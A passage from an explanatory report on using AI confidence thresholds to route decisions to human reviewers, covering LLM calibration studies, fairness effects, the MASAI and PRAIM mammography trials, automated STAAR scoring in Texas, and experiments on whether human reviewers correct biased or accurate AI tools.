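High confidence was a reasonable guide for a few models on a test of logical proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's calibration error at the highest confidence level was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1. According to the paper, it is unsafe to rely on high confidence from most of the models tested. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A confidence threshold would therefore refer almost none of their errors to human review.

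The largest gap between estimated and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%.

The model picked the open conjectures with the highest estimates, which favours those whose estimates are too high, so selection probably explains part of the gap. Open conjectures have little in common with benefit claims, but a confidence threshold selects claims in the same way. The claims above the threshold include both those the system judged correctly and those where its confidence was most inflated.

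### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

A deployer can also estimate a model's confidence by combining the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, or small pieces of text, in its answer. Many commercial providers don't make these probabilities available. A third option is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probability for five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 57% when the answer followed the bare question and 76% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an average of 70%, so it looked better in the first comparison and worse in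 the second. The better measure clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

The five main models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the effect also appeared in four larger ones. If a deployer uses token probability to trigger human review, rewording a prompt could change which people get that review even if every answer stays the same, so the deployer should repeat its calibration check after each change to the prompt. Stated confidence was better for ranking answers than for estimating how likely they were to be right. Its average ECE was 43 points, so a 90% threshold wouldn't have reliably selected answers with at least a 90% chance of being right.

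Agreement has a different weakness, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, with 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

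GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in an exploratory test of three Claude models, including Opus 4.7. Ding also compared the signals directly on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini:

| Signal | Questions with a usable value | Correlation with being right | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across repeated answers | 50 | 0.31 | 30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | 32 |
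| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 50 | 0.19 | 39 |
| Average of the rankings | 50 | 0.30 | 13 |

With so few questions, these differences are mostly noise, and none of the signals was clearly best. Measuring agreement across 50 answers also takes roughly 50 times as much computing as producing one answer. A deployer could reasonably start with stated confidence and use repeated answers only if they catch more errors on its own past cases.

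Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Sánchez's test, when any of the six companies' models got a question wrong, at least four of them did so 47% of the time. That figure fell to 14% under a revised grading scheme, but the models still tended to get the same questions wrong.

### Errors that no reviewer sees

Sánchez's counts show how many confident errors a threshold can let through without review. In a second condition, the models had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. The table shows what would have happened if a deployer had referred every answer below 90% confidence to a reviewer. It leaves out four Fable 5 answers that had no numerical confidence, all of which were wrong.

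| Model | Answers referred | Wrong answers referred | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 |

The confidence threshold misses 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors. Someone reviewing only the referred answers could easily conclude that it works well, because four of those five answers are wrong. Fable 5's confidence varies more, so the same threshold catches most of its errors, but it also refers almost a third of the model's answers.

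These counts probably overstate the problem, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in which a date or an amount was in an unexpected form. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80%, but Sánchez's provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%. Even with the lower figure, a confidence threshold of 80% would miss about half the errors.

Better calibration would reduce the number of confident errors, but the agency would still need to know how many remain. It can estimate an upper limit on the error rate by checking a random sample of the automatic decisions. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 0.99^300 = 4.9% of the time, so 300 cases without an error are enough to set the limit at about 1% with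 95% confidence. For any sample of *n* cases without an error, the limit at that confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Random cases checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Sánchez used the same reasoning to audit the grader. In a review that hid the model's name and the grader's verdict, all 25 sampled answers that the grader had passed were correct. Sánchez notes that this is still consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 13%, a slightly more cautious limit than the one in the table.

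Even with a 1% limit on errors, up to 90 decisions a month could be wrong if the agency settles 9,000 claims a month automatically. With 100 random checks a month, the agency needs three months to reach a sample of 300, and it has to start again if the benefit rules or the software change in the meantime.

The sample is even less informative about small groups. If 5% of claimants have a disability that affects how they fill in the form, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no errors among those 15 rules out only error rates above 18%. To get the 1% limit for this group, the agency has to check 300 of their claims. It should also sample refusals separately from approvals, since almost all the errors could be wrongful refusals even when the overall error rate is low.

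### Better on average, worse for some

Raising the confidence threshold usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that doing so can also widen the gaps between groups. They tested five datasets in which a model could learn a shortcut that works for most cases. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis. The model can be confident in these errors because it treats the missing tube as a strong sign that the X-ray is normal.

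In a test about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers raised the confidence threshold until the system settled only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a test on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

Suppose the X-ray system reads scans from 100 patients without a tube and gets 60 right. Its confidence is above the threshold for 20 of the correct readings and 25 of the 40 wrong ones. The system then decides those 45 cases with 44% accuracy, compared with 60% across all 100.

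This doesn't necessarily make the group worse off. The other 55 patients now go to a doctor, and if the doctor is right 90% of the time, total errors fall from 40 to about 31. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the system kept, so their results don't show how each group fares once people have handled the rest. But the 25 patients with confident errors gain nothing from the referrals, and the hospital could see the average rise and conclude that the system is safe for them.

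Jones and colleagues also tried a training method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which is designed to produce similar accuracy in every group. Raising the threshold on the resulting models improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires each training case to be labelled by group, so a lender that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity can't use it to protect ethnic minorities.

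### Who waits for a person

Unequal referral also affects how long people wait. Suppose the agency refers 10% of employees' claims and 30% of self-employed people's claims, and a review takes 20 days. If automatic decisions are immediate, the average wait is 0.1 × 20 = 2 days for employees and 0.3 × 20 = 6 days for self-employed people. But each claimant either gets an answer at once or waits 20 days, and self-employed claimants are three times as likely to wait.

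The agency could instead refer 20% of each group. If the groups are the same size, the number of reviews would stay the same and both groups would wait 4 days on average. But a third of the self-employed claimants who would have had a review would lose it to employees whose claims the system rated as safer, which would lead to more errors if the system's confidence is accurate. Cutting the review time to 10 days would halve the gap in average waits without taking a review from anyone, and paying claimants provisionally while they wait would make the remaining delay less harmful.

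Referral rates can differ between groups for good reasons. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested systems that predict how pupils will answer questions, using a threshold that referred about 20% of predictions. The rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were between 19% and 22%. Rates varied more by age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't treat this as unfair, because no group had more referrals than the difficulty of its cases warranted. But the difficulty might have an avoidable cause, such as a lack of training data on older pupils.

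A deployer can also abuse a referral rule. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions may use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would rather not serve. A lender could send unwanted applicants to a slow review, wait for some of them to give up, and blame the software. To check for this, reviewers can judge the referred cases without seeing the system's outputs. If they agree with the system on 98% of the referred cases from one group but only 80% of those from other groups, the system's confidence is too low for the first group, whether or not anyone intended it.

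### Hide an uncertain output or show it with a warning?

In some organisations a human reviewer makes every decision, and the system's uncertainty affects only what the reviewer sees. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two such designs under UK law. *Selective abstention* hides uncertain outputs from the reviewer, so it is both a cap and a form of referral. *Selective friction* shows the reviewer every output but marks the uncertain ones with a yellow flag.

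They measure uncertainty with entropy. If the system gives one of two outcomes a probability *p*, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when it puts the odds at 50:50. At 80% confidence, entropy is about 0.72, so flagging every output with an entropy above 0.72 is the same as flagging every output below 80% confidence. With only two outcomes, the method therefore has all the calibration problems of a confidence threshold.

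Their first case is consumer credit. Lenders often have thin or incomplete credit histories for people from under-represented groups, so the system's predictions about them may be less certain. Under abstention, these applicants go to a loan officer who decides without the system's help. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer they get. Under friction, everyone goes through the same process, but an officer might count the flag against the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about an officer who sees "low risk, uncertain" and refuses the loan anyway.

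In their second case, a judge who sees a defendant's risk of reoffending labelled "low risk, uncertain" could respond with a harsher sentence. They compare friction to the written warnings that the *Loomis* court required on COMPAS reports, and doubt that those warnings make judges sceptical of a score they have already seen. The August 2025 version of their paper used content moderation as the second case. A moderator might see a post labelled "hateful, uncertain" only because the system has little data on the writer's dialect. The label could still lead the moderator to remove the post, whereas if the system abstained, the moderator would read the post without having seen a label.

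Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation must then show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold is such a rule, and that longer waits and less consistent decisions count as a particular disadvantage. They think withholding the output (abstention) is harder to justify because organisations have alternatives, including friction and better calibration. They consider direct discrimination unlikely because uncertainty is too loosely connected to any one protected characteristic.

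The argument is strong on delay but less convincing on the loss of the output. An applicant might well benefit if the officer doesn't see an uncertain and possibly biased score, particularly if the score would have anchored the officer. Sargeant and colleagues don't claim to have shown that friction leads to better decisions, and they call for research on whether reviewers override flagged outputs more often for some groups. Until someone does that research, a legal preference for friction isn't enough reason to think applicants are better off with it.

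Neither design covers unflagged outputs. If officers routinely approve these without thinking, the decisions may count as solely automated under Article 22A of the UK GDPR. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organisations log each output's uncertainty, whether it triggered a flag, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

UK public bodies also have a duty to look for bias before they use a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. On that reasoning, a UK benefits agency that never asked its supplier about calibration within groups could be in breach even if the system turned out to be fair.

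### Fixes that pull in different directions

The most direct fix is to recalibrate the system for each group. In the earlier example, the system's confidence for the 200 self-employed claimants would drop from 90% to 70%, and their cases would go to a caseworker. If the caseworker is right 90% of the time, errors among them would fall from 60 to 20. But all 200 would wait 20 days, including the 140 whose outputs were already right, so recalibration would make waiting times less equal between groups even as it reduced the inequality in errors.

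Separate thresholds for each group could even out the waits, and Sargeant and colleagues list them among the less discriminatory alternatives to abstention. Setting a separate threshold for self-employed claimants is easy enough, because self-employment isn't a protected characteristic. A threshold that depended on a claimant's race or sex would expose the organisation to a claim of direct discrimination, which UK law almost never allows it to justify.

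Both fixes also need enough past cases from each group, and small groups don't have them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds disadvantage small subgroups and that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups. It proposes replacing the threshold with a statistical test. When a subgroup has too few cases to support a prediction, the method relies on the broader groups it belongs to, and it abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. People are therefore not referred just because few others resemble them. But if there are too few cases from self-employed carers, a self-employed carer would get the prediction that fits self-employed people in general, which is wrong if carers' incomes follow a different pattern.

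## What have referral rules achieved in practice?

The best evidence on referral comes from breast cancer screening, where hospitals eventually learn about most of the cancers they missed. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although they find cancer in only about six women per 1,000. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so several programmes have tried using an AI score to decide which images need the most attention.

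### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The largest randomised test is the Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites were randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read the images.

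| Risk score | Readers | What the radiologist had besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Nothing |
| 8–9 | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Above 9.8, about the top 1% | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to turn on the marks only at the end of a reading.

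The radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women with AI (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 women without it (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, even though more than nine in ten examinations in that group had no second reader. The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, and false positives barely changed (772 with AI and 765 without).

A radiologist still read every image, so the system's coverage was zero. The trial supports using a score to remove the second reader, but it didn't test having no radiologist read the image. It also can't separate the effect of referral from the effects of showing radiologists the marks and the score. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know the risk so that they would look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer healthy women with low scores. In another Swedish study they cite, with 55,581 women,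 one radiologist plus AI found only about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. That study used different software, but the comparison suggests that much of MASAI's gain came from how radiologists used the AI.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A stricter measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

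That is a 12% lower rate, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It didn't establish a reduction, although the cancer news site ecancer reported the 12% difference as one.

Screening caught a larger share of the known cancers with AI:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%, compared with 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

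About two-thirds of this improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, though there was no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type. Results from the next screening round would help show how many of the extra findings mattered.

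Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, points out that the evidence of higher detection from randomised trials comes from a single trial of one AI system in one country. The review finds no support for replacing radiologists.

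### A label and an alert: the PRAIM study

In Germany, two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI system called Vara MG.

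The system labelled about 57% of examinations "normal" before anyone read them. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, the radiologist first read the images without help. If they found nothing suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a label nor an alert.

The alert prompts radiologists to look again only when the system disagrees with a view they have already formed. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

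After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

But PRAIM didn't assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" labels in their work list before choosing. Some read the "normal" images with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This left more of the cancers in the control group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction. The result held up in several checks of the method, but it is less secure than MASAI's. Some of the researchers also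 worked for Vara, which makes the system.

Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

The "normal" label may also have led radiologists to overlook cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 "normal" examinations. In the control group, where their software didn't show the label, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the system had also classified as normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did.

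The difference could have another explanation, because the numbers are so small and assignment was not random. Even at face value, 16 missed cancers are far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after an alert. Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed all 204, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

PRAIM also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations the system labelled "normal". Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But the calculation includes only cancers that somebody found. If the system and both radiologists missed a cancer, it would appear later as an interval cancer, and PRAIM had no interval cancer results when it was published. Those results should be available before anyone decides that radiologists can stop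 reading these examinations.

### Scoring school examinations in Texas

Texas has gone further and removed human scorers from most cases. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored pupils' written answers on the English-language versions of STAAR, the state's standardised tests. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least a quarter of these answers also go to trained human scorers, whose score is final. People score all answers on the Spanish-language tests.

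The figures below cover 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts, calculated from the counts in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

| Route | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To a person: random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| To a person: unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| To a person: low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Engine's score stands | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

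The low-confidence trigger selects roughly the tenth of answers scored with the least confidence. It caught more than that because Cambium Assessment, which runs the scoring engine, retrained the engine during the testing period, and an answer went to a person if either version scored it with low confidence.

Human scorers don't see the engine's score, so the random check compares the engine with them fairly. On that sample, the engine met the agency's standards for every question, including limits on how far its agreement with human scorers could fall below their agreement with each other. The engine did badly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that the trigger picked the right cases. However, Cambium evaluated its own engine, and the random sample included answers that it had used for retraining, which may have inflated the results.

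The random check also excludes answers that the system has already given an automatic zero, such as those that are blank, very short or mostly copied. In third grade, about 16% of essays received a zero this way, including 9.6% with eight words or fewer and 5.4% that mostly repeated the passage or the question. A human scorer would probably give most of them a zero too, but neither the random check nor the confidence trigger can find the exceptions.

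An early dispute also concerned zeros. The teachers' union Texas AFT pointed out that roughly eight in ten written answers on an autumn English exam scored zero, compared with about a quarter in a spring round that only people had scored. The agency replied that many pupils who sit the exam in autumn have already failed it once. The autumn and spring groups are too different for the comparison to show whether automated scoring caused the extra zeros. Having people rescore a random sample of the autumn zeros would be a much better test.

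School districts can request a human rescore for a fee, which the agency waives if the score changes. Dallas requested thousands of rescores, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. This shows that an appeal can be worth making, which favours districts with the money and staff to request one. It doesn't show that a third of all the engine's scores are too low, because a district has an incentive to pick the answers most likely to gain marks, and human scorers also disagree about borderline answers.

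In September 2026, people still had to review at least a quarter of answers, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). The agency had just corrected scores in 11 districts after an annual review, which raised the ratings of five districts and nine schools. The corrections concerned typed answers of a word, number or phrase, which the engine hadn't scored, so they aren't evidence against it.

The clear gain in Texas has been cheaper scoring. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

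### The conditions that made referral work

| | MASAI | PRAIM | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score changed | Whether a second person read the images | How closely people looked, and whether they looked again | Whether any person read the answer |
| Cases no person read | None | None | About 72% |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Radiologists' own choice, with adjustment | Human scores on a random tenth |
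| Check on errors | Biopsies and interval cancers | Biopsies, with interval cancers to follow | Another person's score |
| Main gain | More cancers found with fewer readings | More cancers found | Lower cost |

**The organisation could find its errors later.** If screening misses a dangerous cancer, a doctor usually diagnoses it later, and the researchers can count it. In Texas, no later event reveals a wrong score, but the state keeps the answers, so people can score them again. An employer has neither advantage, and will never know if a rejected applicant does well in another job. A benefits agency can reopen a refused claim and investigate the claimant's circumstances, but it won't learn of a mistake unless it does so or the claimant appeals.

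**The reviewers were skilled.** Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 14 had read screening images for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. They were also willing to overrule the system. They were told to recall women in the top risk group unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of those women. Texas scorers have to pass a qualifying test for each type of question. A hiring manager who fills a few posts a year has much less practice and gets no feedback on the people they turned away. Benefits caseworkers see many more cases, but they also get little feedback on mistaken refusals that nobody challenges.

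**The cases resembled those used to set the thresholds, or staff adjusted the system.** *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 National Health Service sites in the UK ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 live cases, the scores had shifted enough that the thresholds needed resetting. The shift did no harm because the test didn't affect any patient's care. Even in MASAI, the top score covered only 7.2% of examinations instead of the intended 10%. Texas deals with such changes by retraining its engine on human scores from the current tests. A benefits agency could do something similar after a rule change, if it kept enough staff to decide a fresh sample of claims by hand. An employer would find this harder, since each vacancy attracts different applicants, perhaps only a few hundred.

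**High-risk cases got more attention.** MASAI kept two readers for the cases with the highest scores and gave those readers marks to check. PRAIM added a second look at images that a radiologist had dismissed. If either programme had only removed readers from low-risk cases, it would have saved time but probably would not have found more cancers.

An employer that copies this design needs to choose carefully which cases count as high-risk. In screening, a high score brings more human attention to the women who might be harmed by a missed cancer. In hiring, managers usually read the best-ranked applications first, so applicants with low scores get less attention even though a mistake would harm them most. The equivalent of MASAI's second reader would be a second person to review applicants whom the tool is about to reject. A benefits agency can more easily direct review to the people a mistake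 would harm most, by sending doubtful refusals to caseworkers.

Screening also has the advantage that cancer is rare. PRAIM's system could label more than half of all examinations "normal" and be right nearly every time, partly because over 99% of the women had no detectable cancer. If 60 of an employer's 400 applicants could do the job well, the employer has no group it can reject unread with as little risk of error.

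Benefits comes closer than hiring to meeting these conditions, and an agency could create the missing evidence itself. It could randomly assign claims to its current referral rule or a new one, then fully investigate a random sample of refusals under each. It could then compare the rules by the wrongful refusals it found, as MASAI compared screening methods by interval cancers. An employer could interview a few low-scoring applicants chosen at random, without telling the interviewers their scores. But until it hired some of them, it could compare the tool's scores only with the interviewers' opinions.

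## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer reads every case, corrects 30% of the errors, and wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs. This fixes 15 errors and adds 19 new ones. The deployer pays for 1,000 reviews, and the number of errors rises from 50 to 54.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *s* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

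*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

If the system has a 5% error rate, the reviewer's catch rate must be more than 19 times the spoil rate for review to reduce errors. The table shows the same reviewer with better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
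| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

This reviewer helps only if the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If a deployer upgrades its software and the error rate falls below that, the same review does harm.

Counting all errors equally can make review look worse than it is. If the 1,000 outputs are all benefit refusals, and a wrongful refusal costs 1,000 and a wrongful approval costs 200, the 15 fixes save 15,000 and the 19 new errors cost 3,800. Review then saves a net 11,200, but at 30 per case it costs 30,000.

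### The evidence up to 2024

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened results where the AI was better, as in the lower rows of the table.

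The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so many of the systems were weaker than current ones. As systems improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks, and reviewers will add something only when they have information the system lacks. Newer studies look more closely at what reviewers do when the output is biased, when the AI is very good, and when a referral rule determines which cases they see.

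### Following a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Each list had two white men and two men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), all with similarly good CVs, plus one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to pick three people for interview. They did this once without AI, then with recommendations from a simulated tool whose racial bias the researchers controlled. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

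| Tool's recommendations | How often the tool favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The 90% is the share of lists that had two white candidates and one other, not the share of interviews that went to white candidates. Three picks from four qualified people always split two to one. Each white candidate therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each of the others about 55%.

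Because the CVs were equally good, no single choice was a mistake, and a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie was behaving reasonably. The discrimination shows up only when someone counts the choices across many lists, which an individual reviewer seldom does. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether case-by-case review can stop discrimination, though a poor one of whether people catch factual errors. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by some of them. Participants were recruited online, but their hiring experience made no clear difference.

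The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The ICO's recruitment findings give reason to doubt such answers, and this experiment suggests that human review might not remove the bias even where it happens. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem.

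### Ignoring a fair one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern among professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the applicants were real people. The HR staff hired for an adding-up task, and the bankers lent to people who could decide how much to pay back. Participants earned more if they chose well.

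About a third of participants had no AI, another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the two tools equally often. Even when a tool's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the tool.

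Without AI, the participants favoured women and Germans. With the generic tool they favoured men, so its bias affected their decisions even though they often ignored its advice. The fair tool removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. Participants often departed from the fair tool's advice to suit their own preferences. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

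The American participants copied their tool almost exactly and the European ones mostly didn't, but neither group reliably corrected it. Frequent overrides don't help if they are unrelated to the tool's mistakes. A reviewer who tossed a coin to decide whether to override each of the 1,000 outputs in the opening example would, on average, fix 25 errors and overturn 475 correct outputs.

### Better AI and less effort

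A reviewer may also stop checking because the AI is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who can always find the right answer by making an effort. A correct decision is worth 1 and the effort takes away *C*, so the reviewer checks an output only if its chance of being wrong is greater than *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.1. If every output has a 15% chance of being wrong, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better system cuts that chance to 5%, the reviewer checks nothing and lets through five errors in every 100 cases, so the better system leads to worse decisions.

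Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AI tools whose accuracy they knew. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

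| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad AI" | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| "Good AI" | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| "Perfect prediction" | Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the bad AI clearly spent more time on each application than those with the good AI, but the evidence that they made better decisions is thin. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the result is borderline even on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence.

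In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins asks how much accuracy the recruiters lost by relying on the AI instead of making an effort themselves. The table suggests that they lost more by relying on it only partly. In 1,000 applications, recruiters with the good AI would make about 260 errors, compared with 150 if they accepted every recommendation. The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

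Dell'Acqua concludes that employers may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI. These figures only weakly support buying one, because the 85%-accurate tool without a reviewer beat every combination of recruiter and AI except the one with near-perfect predictions. They better support giving reviewers information that the tool doesn't have. The recruiters had short written profiles, and an interview might have told them something new.

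### Human, AI and hybrid selection in Denmark

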